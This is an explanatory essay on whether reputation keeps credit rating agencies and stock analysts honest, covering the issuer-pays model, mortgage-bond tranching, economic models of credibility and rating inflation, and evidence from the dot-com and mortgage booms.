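# Credit rating agencies and securities analysts as tests of reputational discipline

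## Who pays rating agencies and stock analysts, and why reputation was expected to keep them honest

Credit rating agencies are companies that publish opinions on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish forecasts and recommendations about shares. Both advise the same investors repeatedly, and both get much of their income from parties who gain when the advice is favourable. For decades, the standard answer to this conflict of interest was reputational discipline. On this view, an adviser reports honestly because investors who discover a dishonest report will stop listening, and the adviser would lose more in future business than it gained from the report. The US stock boom that ended in 2000 and the US mortgage boom that ended in 2007 both tested this theory. The question of whether reputation keeps advisers honest now also applies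 to AI advisers, meaning AI systems that repeatedly give recommendations or assessments on which users act, because the companies behind them have commercial interests too.

### What a rating is and who uses it

A credit rating condenses the analysis of a borrower or a bond into a grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to D, for a bond in default. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or junk. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash of 2008, S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, while Moody's grades expected loss. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the investment that holders lose in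 a default. Moody's benchmark for its top grade is an expected loss below 0.0016 per cent over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. The limit for the grade Baa1 is 0.605 per cent, or $6,050, which is nearly 380 times as high, though both grades are investment grade.

Pension funds and university endowments use ratings because they lack the staff and data to study every bond they buy. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, acknowledged that investors in bonds backed by risky mortgages generally could not see the individual loans. Such a buyer comes close to being a trusting investor, who takes the grade at face value. Lenders write ratings into contracts, so a downgrade can oblige a borrower to post collateral or repay at once. Regulators use ratings to set banks' capital and to limit what funds may hold, which gives a rating some value regardless of its accuracy (its "regulatory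 licence").

### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a book about American railroads that he sold to investors. Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch followed between 1916 and 1924. All four earned their revenue from readers. White (2009) told the Senate that three small American agencies still did.

The large agencies switched in the early 1970s to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of the bond pays for the rating. In *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the economic literature, Jeon and Lovo (2013) attribute the switch partly to the high-speed photocopier. A rating is only a few letters long, and once one subscriber could cheaply copy the ratings manual for everyone else, few people had reason to buy it. Charging issuers solved this problem and allowed the agencies to publish their ratings for free.

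Issuers typically pay a rating agency 4 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the amount borrowed to rate a new long-term corporate bond, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue. Each fee is small relative to the bond, but ratings brought in $1.78 billion of Moody's $2.26 billion revenue in 2007. Issuers often pay the fee in two parts. The law professor John Coffee, in congressional testimony quoted by Jeon and Lovo, described a first payment for explaining the agency's model and indicating the likely grade, and a second for delivering the rating if the client wants to go on. A client who dislikes the indicated grade can stop there, and investors never learn of it. This allows rating shopping, in which an issuer collects several assessments and publishes only the most favourable.

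### How a pool of mortgages yields AAA bonds

Structured finance made a rating far more valuable to the party paying for it. A bank pools many loans and sells them to a company set up for the purpose, which issues bonds that are repaid from the loan payments. When the loans are home mortgages, the bonds are called residential mortgage-backed securities, or RMBS. The bonds are divided into classes called tranches, each with its own rating and its own place in the order in which they take losses.

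A pool of mortgages worth 100 might be divided into tranches in the proportions that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gives for a typical residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS). The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and each higher tranche loses money only after all those below it have been wiped out.

| Tranche | Size | Pool losses it absorbs | Left if the pool loses 10 | Left if the pool loses 25 |
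|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80 | beyond 20 | 80 | 75 |
| AA and A | 15 | from 5 to 20 | 10 | 0 |
| BBB | 3 | from 2 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| BB and unrated | 2 | the first 2 | 0 | 0 |

If foreclosure recovers half of each loan, 40 of the 100 in mortgages must default before AAA holders lose anything. Risky loans can therefore support a safe bond without fraud. Vickie Tillman, who ran the ratings business at S&P, gave senators a similar example in *Testimony of Vickie A. Tillman* (2007). She described $1.3 million of loans backing $1 million of AAA bonds, with a cushion sized to survive conditions drawn partly from the Great Depression. She called this a 30 per cent cushion, but it is 23 per cent of the loans, and AAA holders bear any loss beyond that.

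The protection depends on borrowers not all failing together. The Commission's staff illustrate this with two bonds, each with an even chance of paying $1 or nothing. A senior claim takes the first dollar paid, and a junior claim takes the second. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails only when both bonds do, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the junior claim fails when either does, with probability 0.75. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail with probability 0.5, so neither is safer than a single bond. Real mortgages lie somewhere between these cases, because a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once, and the agency has to estimate how closely their defaults are linked.

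The agency's estimate determines how large the AAA tranche may be, which affects the issuer's interest bill. Suppose AAA bonds pay 5 per cent interest and the lower tranches pay 9 per cent on average. For every $100 of mortgages, with $80 in AAA bonds, the yearly interest is $4 plus $1.80, or $5.80. If the agency accepts a cushion of $15 instead of $20, the interest falls to $4.25 plus $1.35, or $5.60. On a $1 billion pool of the same mortgages, that saves $2 million a year. Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, says issuers want as much senior debt as possible, above a junior layer large enough to keep the claim of low risk credible. Issuers could also work out in advance how large a AAA tranche S&P would allow, because S&P licensed its mortgage model to the market. Tillman told the Senate that the vast majority of those involved in issuing RMBS used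 the model regularly.

Banks then repeated the operation with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool bonds or loans. Many CDOs held the BBB tranches of RMBS, and in the Commission's typical example, 76 per cent of such a CDO was again rated AAA. As the table shows, a BBB tranche is wiped out once its pool has lost 5. If every pool behind the CDO loses that much, the CDO loses all its collateral and even its AAA bonds are wiped out. The AAA ratings therefore depended heavily on the estimated correlation between losses in different pools. Jeon and Lovo report that roughly 60 per cent of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, against less than 1 per cent of corporate issues.

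### What analysts produce and how their employers earn

Sell-side analysts write for clients, unlike analysts at investment funds, whose work stays inside the fund. A sell-side analyst typically follows a dozen or so companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings, often sets a price that each share might reach within a year, and recommends that clients buy, hold or sell. Rating agencies say they don't give such advice and assess only credit risk.

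In the 1990s fund managers seldom paid directly for stock analysts' research. They rewarded a helpful broker by sending orders through its trading desk, which earned the broker a commission on each share traded. A buy recommendation can bring orders from any client, while a sell recommendation brings them mostly from clients who already own the stock.

The larger firms also earned fees from the companies their analysts covered, which hired them to sell new shares and bonds and to advise on mergers. These firms therefore served both investors and issuers, and the issuers paid in large single sums. If a company raises $100 million in shares and pays its underwriters 7 per cent, they earn $7 million. At a commission of 5 cents a share, clients would have to trade 140 million shares to generate the same income.

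Mariano (2008) writes in *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* that a rating agency collects its fee before it assesses anything, whereas an investment bank can make an analyst's pay depend on the recommendation. Coffee's account of the second fee suggests that agencies have more of a conflict of interest than this contrast implies.

### The argument from reputation

Under the issuer-pays model, rating agencies earn their fees from the issuers they grade, which could tempt them to sell good grades. *The Economist* argued in April 1996, in a passage that Mariano quotes, that concern for reputation should discourage this. An issuer pays for a rating because a good one lowers the interest it must offer, but the rating has that effect only while investors believe it. If investors lose faith, they will ignore the grades and issuers will have no reason to pay for them, so "market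 forces should make rating agencies careful of their good names".

Tillman (2006), in *Testimony of Vickie A. Tillman*, made the same case to the Senate Banking Committee and added that the damage to S&P's reputation, "and thus its bottom line", would far exceed the fees from any specific issuer if the market thought issuers had influenced its opinions. She said that no single issuer supplied more than a negligible percentage of S&P's rating fees. She thought free publication also helped, because anyone in the world could check and criticise the ratings. She also listed internal barriers: committees assigned the ratings, and analysts neither marketed the service nor earned more for a higher rating. She remarked that most issuers thought their ratings were too low.

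Legal scholars called this the "reputational-capital" view and used it to argue against new legal constraints on rating agencies. Hunt quotes Steven Schwarcz, who wrote in 2002 that the profit motive already gave agencies a reason to be accurate and that further regulation would only add cost. Gregory Husisian had argued in 1990 against making agencies liable for negligence, reasoning that each one "sells its reputation along with every rating".

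The defenders' evidence varied in quality. The strongest was S&P's default record: over 2001–2005, 1.95 per cent of the companies it rated investment grade defaulted, against 24.36 per cent of those below. These figures show that S&P could rank companies, but not whether it held mortgage bonds to the same standard. Tillman also cited a survey in which 87 per cent of bond investors called the conflicts manageable or non-existent, but this measures investors' trust, which an inflated rating would exploit. Two Federal Reserve economists, Covitz and Harrison (2004), addressed the question more directly in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. They examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P to see how far the bond market had anticipated the downgrades, since an agency that held back bad news to please an issuer would leave investors to discover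 it first. They concluded that concern for reputation dominated, but their data came from before the mortgage boom.

The argument that reputation would keep rating agencies honest depends largely on their having many paying clients. Slides from Competition Policy International, a publisher on competition law, attribute the issuer-pays model's lack of trouble from 1970 to 1999 partly to the agencies' concern for their long-run reputations and partly to the thousands of companies and governments that issued bonds. An agency with thousands of clients loses little by offending one. In structured finance, a small group of major banks arranged the deals, so an agency that offended one put more of its business at risk. Coffee (2008) raised a separate problem, which is that the regulatory licence would keep issuers hiring agencies even if everyone knew the ratings were inflated.

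Reputation was also expected to keep analysts honest. A fund manager who lost money on a broker's recommendations could place the next order with another broker. Analysts also signed their reports and could take a good reputation with them to another employer, whereas a rating committee's reputation belonged to the agency.

### The two test cases

The analysts' test came first. Share prices, especially those of internet and telecommunications companies, climbed through the late 1990s while analysts recommended buying far more often than selling. The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Many analysts were still recommending its shares that autumn, and the three big rating agencies kept it at investment grade until a few days before the bankruptcy. S&P blamed deception by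 Enron's executives, one of whom admitted in a guilty plea to manipulating the company's rating. In April 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published internal e-mails from the brokerage Merrill Lynch in which analysts disparaged shares they were recommending. Ten large investment banks reached the Global Settlement with regulators a year later.

The agencies kept their business after the Enron affair, and the mortgage boom then enlarged it. Subprime lending, to borrowers with weak credit, grew rapidly from 2004. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. S&P tightened its mortgage model that June, and in February 2007 it warned that it might downgrade bonds from deals closed only the year before. Mass downgrades began in July.

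In September 2007 Tillman testified again before the same Senate committee. She pointed out that upgrades of S&P's mortgage bonds had outnumbered downgrades by about seven to one between 1994 and 2006, and argued that inflated ratings would have produced the reverse. But American house prices had risen for most of that period, and a borrower in trouble can sell or refinance while prices rise, so the record could not show whether the ratings had been careful or lucky. Moody's alone eventually downgraded 36,346 tranches. Lehman Brothers still held investment-grade ratings on the morning it declared bankruptcy, 15 September 2008. *Rating Agencies and Reputational Risk* (Reiss, 2009) reports that two weeks later Tillman defended S&P in the *Wall Street Journal* by citing the safeguards she had listed in 2006: rating committees, a separate commercial staff, and analysts whose pay did not depend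 on the fee.

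## When lost future business outweighs a fee earned today

Tillman defended S&P by comparing the cost of a lost reputation with the fees from any one issuer. That comparison can favour honesty for one adviser and dishonesty for another, and a short calculation shows what the result depends on.

### A simple honesty condition

Suppose an adviser earns a steady profit from honest reports, and a client offers it an extra gain, g, for one favourable report. The discount factor, δ, is the value the adviser puts today on a dollar of profit one period from now. V is the value, at the start of the next period, of all the profit the adviser can expect from then on if it keeps its good name. Investors expose a dishonest report with probability d, and the adviser then loses a share λ of its future business.

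An honest report leaves the adviser with future profits worth δV today. After a dishonest report, it keeps all of V with probability 1 − d and only (1 − λ)V with probability d, so its expected future profits are worth δV − δdλV. The dishonest report therefore brings in g and costs δdλV. Inflating does not pay if

g ≤ δ · d · λ · V

If an adviser earns an honest profit of 10 a period and has a discount factor of 0.9, V is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If dishonesty has a 0.2 chance of being exposed, and exposure would lose the adviser half its future business, the threshold for a dishonest gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 9. The adviser refuses a gain of 8 but accepts a gain of 10, even though it is risking a business worth 100.

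Jeon and Lovo note that certification works only if the agency's reputational capital exceeds the gain from a false certificate. In this example, it must be about eleven times the gain, because exposure is unlikely and would lose the adviser only half its business. The same threshold applies to an adviser that plans to inflate every period until investors catch it. If each inflated report brings in an extra 12, that plan is worth about 111, compared with 100 for honesty.

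Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption changed | Largest gain the adviser refuses |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Exposure comes after four periods instead of one | 6.6 |
| Discount factor of 0.8, which also cuts V to 50 | 4 |
| Chance of exposure of 0.05 | 2.25 |
| Exposure costs a tenth of future business | 1.8 |
| Exposure is certain and costs all future business | 90 |

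The condition leaves out fines, lawsuits and conscience, all of which favour honesty. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's fees and who expects to leave before the bonds mature has much less to lose than the company does. Finally, the condition treats d and λ as fixed, although both depend on what investors believe about the adviser.

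### Seven conditions for reputational discipline

Reputation restrains an adviser only if exposure would actually harm the adviser itself. For that to happen, the market must meet seven conditions.

1. Misreports come to light. This is hard to ensure when a report states a probability. Suppose an agency's own analysis gives each of 100 bonds a 1 per cent chance of default, and it publishes a grade that implies 0.1 per cent. If the bonds default independently, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them defaults, and then investors have nothing to complain about.

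2. Blame reaches the adviser. Investors who lose money have to attribute the loss to a dishonest report and not to bad luck, a general crash or lies by the borrower, which was S&P's explanation for its Enron rating. Attribution is harder still when all the agencies gave the same grade, because no rival then has a better record for comparison.

3. The adviser's identity lasts. If a disgraced adviser could start again under a new name and win back 80 of the 100 its business was worth, exposure would cost it only 20. The threshold in the example would fall from 9 to 3.6.

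4. The people it deceives control its income. Investors don't pay for ratings under the issuer-pays model, so their distrust hurts an agency only if it makes issuers stop buying. The regulatory licence weakens that link, as Coffee warned. Jeon and Lovo cite a study by Kisgen and Strahan of Dominion Bond Rating Service, whose ratings gained official standing with US regulators in 2003. The change in legal status affected the yields on bonds that Dominion rated, most strongly around the investment-grade boundary, where rules most often apply.

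5. Future business is large compared with the present gain. A firm that is close to failure, or about to leave a market, has little to lose however good its name. A healthy firm can face the same problem if a new product brings very high fees, since g may then grow much faster than V.

6. No other audience rewards leniency. Exposure informs issuers as well as investors. If it costs an agency 50 in business that depends on investors' trust, but attracts 40 from issuers looking for an easy grader, the net loss is 10 and the threshold falls to 1.8.

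7. The visible record is unselected. Investors can judge an adviser only by the reports they see, and rating shopping keeps unfavourable ones out of sight. Agencies can also hide their own errors. Mariano (2012), in *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry*, quotes a 2008 report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a committee at one agency. The committee knew that a faulty model lay behind the ratings of almost a dozen securities, and it left the ratings in place for several months. According to the agency, committee members took into account its reputational interest in not making the error public. Concern for reputation gave them a reason to conceal a mistake.

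An unselected record also matters in theory. In the model of *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), even a small fraction of sellers who can manipulate the records consumers use to judge them can significantly lower social welfare.

Even a large adviser can have a low threshold if exposure is unlikely, because the terms in the honesty condition are multiplied together. An adviser with future business worth 10,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of exposure has a threshold of only 4.5 if exposure would cost it half its business. The adviser in the first example is a hundredth of that size but has twice the threshold.

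### Building credibility and spending it

The honesty condition does not explain why clients leave after a false report. In most economic models of reputation, they leave because they are unsure what kind of adviser they have and revise their opinion after each report.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a decision-maker who relies on an informant with uncertain motives. The informant may be a friend, who wants the decision-maker to do well, or an enemy, who gains from misleading her. Both can claim to be friends, so she can learn the difference only from what they do. An enemy who lies at once gets one small benefit and loses all influence. The enemy may therefore report accurately for a long time, exactly as a friend would, to build credibility and gain more from a lie when more is at stake.

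Trust accumulates with each true report. Suppose the decision-maker initially thinks that friend and enemy are equally likely, and she expects an enemy to report truthfully half the time. After one true report, the probability that she is dealing with a friend is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent after a second true report and to 89 per cent after a third. A single false report reduces it to zero, because a friend in this example never lies or errs.

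True reports are weaker evidence that a source is a friend if the recipient expects enemies to tell the truth most of the time. If enemies tell the truth 95 per cent of the time, three true reports raise the probability that the source is a friend only from 50 to 54 per cent. Similarly, we would expect years of accurate corporate ratings both from an honest agency and from an opportunistic one that had not yet faced enough temptation to risk its reputation. A good record in a market where agencies gain little from inaccurate ratings is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave where they could gain much more.

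Sobel's theory still partly supports reputational discipline, since the prospect of future influence can keep an adviser honest for a long time without a binding contract. But the client has no assurance that the advice will stay honest when the stakes rise.

### Lies that look like mistakes

In the example above, a false report ruins the informant because honest informants never make mistakes, but financial advisers often do. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to people whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as corporate insiders or market "gurus" whose announcements move prices.

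An insider who privately learns good news about a company can profit by announcing bad news, buying shares after the price drops and waiting for the truth to emerge. If the insider's information were perfect, investors would recognize the lie as soon as the good news became public. When the information is imperfect, they can't be sure the insider lied, because an honest insider would sometimes make the same announcement by mistake.

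Suppose an honest insider is right 80 per cent of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but, a quarter of the time, announces the opposite of what it indicates. The opportunist is therefore right 65 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). If investors start out thinking the two types are equally likely, a wrong announcement lowers the probability that the insider is honest from 50 to 36 per cent. Three correct announcements in a row then raise it to 52 per cent.

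The opportunist can repeat this many times "without ever being fully found out". Investors who understand the danger give less weight to every announcement, so honest insiders also lose influence. Benabou and Laroque concluded that when outsiders cannot easily verify honesty, restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary to keep prices informative. A trading ban directly reduces what insiders gain by lying, whereas reputation deters them only through the small chance that someone recognises the lie.

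Rating agencies, too, can present an inflated rating as a reasonable mistake, because an honest AAA rating allows for a small chance of default, and an honest estimate of that chance can be wrong. This is easier when the bond is harder to analyse.

### Why a trusted agency may inflate more

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, used this approach to examine the agencies' defence that inflating ratings would be too dangerous for their reputations. They concluded that the defence holds only if a large enough fraction of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

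In the model Jeon and Lovo describe, a single agency rates projects that need money from investors. The agency is either committed, which means it always rates truthfully regardless of profit, or opportunistic, which means it chooses the rating that earns it the most profit over time. Investors cannot observe the agency's type, and its reputation is the probability they assign to its being committed.

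A project with a low rating does not go ahead, so the agency earns no fee from it. A high rating earns a fee, which rises with the agency's reputation because a trusted rating does more to attract investors. An opportunistic agency that finds a bad project must therefore choose between earning nothing today and rating the project highly for a fee. The high rating puts its reputation at some risk, because investors later see how highly rated projects perform and update their beliefs about the agency.

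An example with illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper, shows how the choice changes as reputation grows. Suppose half of all bonds are good and half are bad, and that 2 per cent of the good bonds and 30 per cent of the bad ones default. A committed agency gives high ratings only to good bonds, so 2 per cent of its highly rated bonds default. If an agency gives every bond a high rating, 16 per cent of its highly rated bonds default. A highly rated bond is therefore eight times as likely to default if the agency rates every bond highly, so a default divides the odds that the agency is committed by eight.

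If investors thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the agency was committed, one default lowers that to 11 per cent. If they were 99 per cent sure, it falls only to 93 per cent, since they mostly attribute the default to bad luck. Trusted agencies have less to gain from being strict, too. An agency that turns down a bad bond gives up a fee to improve its reputation, but a reputation of 99 per cent can rise by at most one percentage point. A trusted agency also gives up a larger fee than a less trusted one could charge.

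All of this pushes an opportunistic agency towards inflating its ratings as its reputation improves. Mathis and colleagues found that once rating complex products becomes a major source of income, such an agency always has some probability of being too lax, and is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough. A committed agency still rates truthfully, but investors cannot tell the two types apart.

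This result undermines the view that an agency with a strong reputation has too much to lose to be dishonest. In this model, a strong reputation also lets the agency charge more for an inflated rating and makes investors slower to suspect the inflation.

### Why other income matters

Income from simpler ratings adds to what an agency could lose without adding much to what it can gain by inflating complex ones. Suppose an agency, like the adviser in the earlier example, earns total honest profits of 10 a period and does better by inflating only if the gain exceeds 9. Suppose also that lax standards would bring in an extra 1.5 for every 1 it honestly earns from complex products. If complex products provide 4 of the 10, the gain from inflating is 6 and honesty is more profitable. If they provide 7, the gain is 10.5 and inflating is more profitable. The switch comes when complex products provide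 6, even though the agency's total future business is the same in every case.

The protection depends on investors trusting an agency's corporate ratings less after it issues a bad mortgage rating. If they judged the two separately, an agency caught inflating mortgage ratings would keep its corporate business, so the income from that business would not deter the inflation. In *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, deHaan (2016) considered such a spillover plausible after 2008, partly because both kinds of rating carried the same brands and looked identical.

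But a diversified agency can become less diversified if demand for complex products grows quickly and their share of its income rises. It may then no longer have good reason to be strict, even if its management and values have not changed.

### Cycles of trust

The same incentives can make trust rise and fall repeatedly. An agency with a weak reputation earns low fees, so it gives up little by turning down a bad bond. Investors also learn a good deal from the refusal. With the proportions of good and bad bonds used above, if investors expect an opportunistic agency to turn down half of the bad bonds and a committed one to turn down all of them, each refusal doubles the odds that the agency is committed. Three refusals raise a reputation of 20 per cent to 67 per cent.

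As its reputation improves, the agency can charge more and each further refusal adds less to its reputation, so it begins to inflate ratings. Investors may not notice for some time if few bonds default. When enough of them do, trust falls, which lowers the agency's fees and makes strictness worthwhile again. The agency can recover because investors never become fully certain that it is opportunistic. Recovery can be slow, however. deHaan cites Mathis and colleagues among the theorists who show that users may rely less on ratings for long periods after a damaging event.

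Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) describe a different way for an agency to build trust that it later exploits. Agencies sometimes rate companies that have not asked or paid for a rating. An unfavourable unsolicited rating improves the agency's reputation by showing investors that it is willing to be harsh. It also warns other companies what may happen if they refuse to buy a rating, which allows the agency to charge more. As Jeon and Lovo explain, the agency in this model first builds a reputation for truthfulness and then sells high ratings to issuers willing to pay for them. Investors should therefore be careful about treating harshness as proof of honesty, because an agency risks much less income by being harsh to a company that pays nothing than by being harsh to a client.

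*Reputations and Credit Ratings*, by Baghai and Becker, examines a later episode in which a procedural mistake shut S&P out of much of the market for rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Most of these bonds had ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's standards with its competitors' on the same securities. They found that after the mistake S&P eased its standards relative to the others and partly recovered the number of deals it was hired to rate. This does not fit a cycle in which agencies recover by being strict. S&P had not lost the business because investors discovered inflated ratings, but the episode suggests that an agency that loses business may win it back by pleasing issuers, a route missing from a model in which investors' beliefs alone determine the fee.

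The cycle above arises even if the economy never changes. Booms and recessions also change an agency's incentives. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (2010) models an agency that is more likely to issue less accurate ratings in a boom.

### What the growth in AAA ratings can prove

Mathis and colleagues looked for signs that agencies had become laxer in rating subprime RMBS, the kind of complex product their argument concerns. They found that, other things being equal, the three main agencies had rated a growing proportion of these securities AAA over the previous eight years. Their model predicts this pattern if complex products were becoming a major source of income for agencies that already had strong reputations.

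The finding is evidence that standards loosened, but much weaker evidence of why. Rating inflation means publishing a better rating than the agency's own information supports, and the AAA share does not show what the agencies privately believed. According to Jeon and Lovo, Fitch's model in 2007 was based on the assumption that house prices would keep rising, and it would have broken down if they had fallen by 2 per cent. An agency that sincerely trusted such a model could also have approved very large AAA tranches.

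Honest error and commercial pressure are hard to separate here, because an agency that earns more from large AAA tranches has less reason to question an assumption that permits them. The timing does not help distinguish them either, because house prices and the agencies' business in complex products both grew for most of those years. A rising AAA share could therefore reflect overconfidence, deliberately inflated ratings or both.

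Mariano offers another explanation, in which concern for reputation itself makes ratings less accurate. The agencies in her model have no conflict of interest and want only to appear competent. Some have precise private information about a project and others have noisy information, and investors do not know which are which. When public opinion strongly favours a project, an agency with noisy information may ignore its own doubts and give the rating everyone expects, because it would look incompetent if it alone dissented and turned out to be wrong. Before the crisis, most investors thought mortgage securities were safe. On this account, that gave the agencies a reputational reason to rate those securities highly even without pressure from issuers.

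Competition changes the outcome in Mariano's model but does not necessarily improve it. An agency that fears replacement may contradict public opinion to look well informed. It may also give a good rating to avoid a second opinion, since a bad rating could lead the issuer to call in a new agency and give it a chance to prove itself. In Jeon and Lovo's model, an entrant that must reach a certain reputation within a limited time cannot credibly promise to rate truthfully, and the public never learns how accurate its information is.

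A reputation for ability can also make a trusted expert more cautious, the reverse of what Mathis and colleagues predict for a trusted agency. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an expert with a high reputation becomes less willing to recommend a risky project, because a failure would be stronger evidence against her ability than a success would be for it. The result depends on that imbalance, and the paper includes a counterexample without it in which the relationship can reverse. Whether a good reputation makes an adviser careful or lax therefore depends partly on what the reputation is for, and rating agencies want to be known for both honesty and competence.

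The explanations imply different remedies. If agencies inflate ratings because issuers pay only for high ones, changing how agencies are paid should help, and Mathis and colleagues proposed a "platform-pays" model to do this. But if agencies conform to public opinion to protect their reputation for competence, they will still conform when someone else pays. Mariano warns that removing conflicts of interest may not be enough to secure the best possible ratings.

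## Why rating quality falls in booms

An agency's incentive to rate carefully depends on the fees it can earn now and the business it might lose later, and both change with the economy. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Heski Bar-Isaac and Joel Shapiro model an agency that chooses how much to spend on accuracy, not whether to lie, and find that it spends less in a boom than in a slump.

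### What an agency gains by catching a bad investment

In each period an issuer brings the agency one investment. A share a of investments are good and never default. The rest are bad and default with probability p. The agency pays an analyst a wage w, and the analyst spots a bad investment with probability z(w), which rises with the wage but by less for each extra dollar. Analysts always recognise good investments, so the only possible mistake is a good rating for a bad one. The wage can also stand for other spending on quality, such as better models or more time for each rating.

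The issuer pays a fee f for a good rating and nothing for a bad one. Investors cannot see what the agency spends, so they judge it by results. If an investment with a good rating defaults, they never again buy anything the agency rates, and its business is over. With V as the value of its future business and δ as the discount factor, the agency chooses w to maximise

f · [a + (1 − a)(1 − z)] − w + δ · [1 − (1 − a)(1 − z)p] · V

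The first square bracket is the probability that the agency gives a good rating and collects its fee. The second is the probability that it still has its reputation in the next period. At the best wage, one more dollar of pay brings in exactly one dollar of benefit:

(1 − a) · z′(w) · (δpV − f) = 1

Here z′(w) is the accuracy that the extra dollar buys, and 1 − a is the chance that the investment is bad, which enters because extra accuracy makes no difference when the investment is good. The last bracket is the agency's gain from catching a bad investment. The agency avoids a probability p of losing future business worth δV, but it gives up the fee f. If f is larger than δpV, the agency loses money by catching bad investments and has no reason to pay for accuracy. This comparison between f and δpV is the honesty condition of the previous section, in the case where the agency can be found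 out only through a default and would then lose all its future business.

Booms weaken a rating agency's incentive to catch bad investments. Fees rise, fewer investments are bad, and the bad ones are less likely to default while the boom lasts. Suppose δ is 0.95 and V stays at 6. In a slump with p = 0.6 and f = 1, the agency's gain from catching a bad investment is 0.95 × 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.42. In a boom with p = 0.4 and f = 1.3, the gain falls to 0.98.

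The effect on accuracy depends on how much skill money can buy. If 65 per cent of investments are good and z(w) = √(1.4w), the agency catches 59 per cent of bad investments in the slump and 24 per cent in the boom. (With booms and slumps equally likely in each period, these choices do give the agency a future worth about 6.)

Investors would have trouble noticing the decline in rating quality. Bad investments make up 18 per cent of well-rated investments in the slump and 29 per cent in the boom. But bad investments default less often in a boom, so the default rate among well-rated investments rises only from 10.8 to 11.6 per cent. If a slump followed, 17.4 per cent of the investments rated well in the boom would default.

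Investors in the model punish an agency much more severely than real investors did. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro point to the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen after the Enron affair, but they acknowledge that the rating agencies suffered nothing similar from the financial crisis. A milder punishment makes the problem worse. If a default cost the agency only half of its future business, the gain from catching a bad investment would be 0.71 in the slump and −0.16 in the boom, so the agency would stop paying for accuracy altogether in the boom.

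### Why it matters how long the boom will last

Rating quality falls in a boom because fees are high now and the agency expects them to fall. A permanent rise in fees would not necessarily lower quality. It would increase what the agency can earn from a lax rating today, but it would also make the agency's future business more valuable, and Bar-Isaac and Shapiro show that either effect can be larger.

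Their basic model has conditions change at random, so a boom today doesn't help predict conditions tomorrow, and V is the same in booms and slumps. If conditions persist, an agency in a boom can expect more good years and has more reason to protect its reputation. If they tend to reverse, an agency in a boom can expect worse years and does best to use up its reputation while fees are high. An agency in a slump then has reason to build up its reputation for the coming boom. The table repeats the example above with illustrative values of V.

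| How conditions change | V in a boom | V in a slump | Gain from catching a bad investment in a boom | Gain in a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 6 | 0.98 | 2.42 |
| They persist | 7 | 5 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| They reverse | 5 | 7 | 0.60 | 2.99 |

Longer booms make ratings more accurate in both booms and slumps, because even an agency in a slump can expect higher future profits. Longer slumps have the opposite effect. On this account, the least reliable ratings come from a boom that the agency expects to end soon.

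The result mostly holds when Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add a second, competing agency. Each agency then has a further reason to be careful, since it gains a monopoly if its rival loses investors' trust, but higher fees and fewer defaults still reduce accuracy in booms.

*The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2011) models an agency that has perfect information about the companies that pay it but can deliberately misreport it. This agency, too, inflates ratings more often in a boom. Some theorists also argue that investors are more trusting in booms.

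### Analysts with offers from banks

Skilled analysts cost more to hire in a boom, so a rating agency that doesn't raise pay gets less accurate ratings. Former agency employees told the *New York Times* in 2010 that, during the mortgage boom, banks such as Goldman Sachs had offered million-dollar pay packages to rating analysts who earned far less. One analyst left Fitch at the height of the boom, and three colleagues from his unit joined financial companies at around the same time.

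S&P had staffing trouble too. In October 2006 an employee wrote in an internal e-mail that the company was "on a downward spiral of morale, analytical leadership/quality and client service". The employee acknowledged that the "severe understaffing" had not hurt revenue or client-service figures, so a manager watching those figures would have seen no reason to hire.

The job offers could also bias the analysts who received them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts had favoured their future employers before moving, but no sign that they had inflated their other ratings.

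Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) traced the careers of analysts who had rated securitized products at Moody's and reached a more favourable conclusion. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so analysts who wanted a job at a bank had a reason to rate accurately. Any favouritism was limited to a small part of what these analysts rated.

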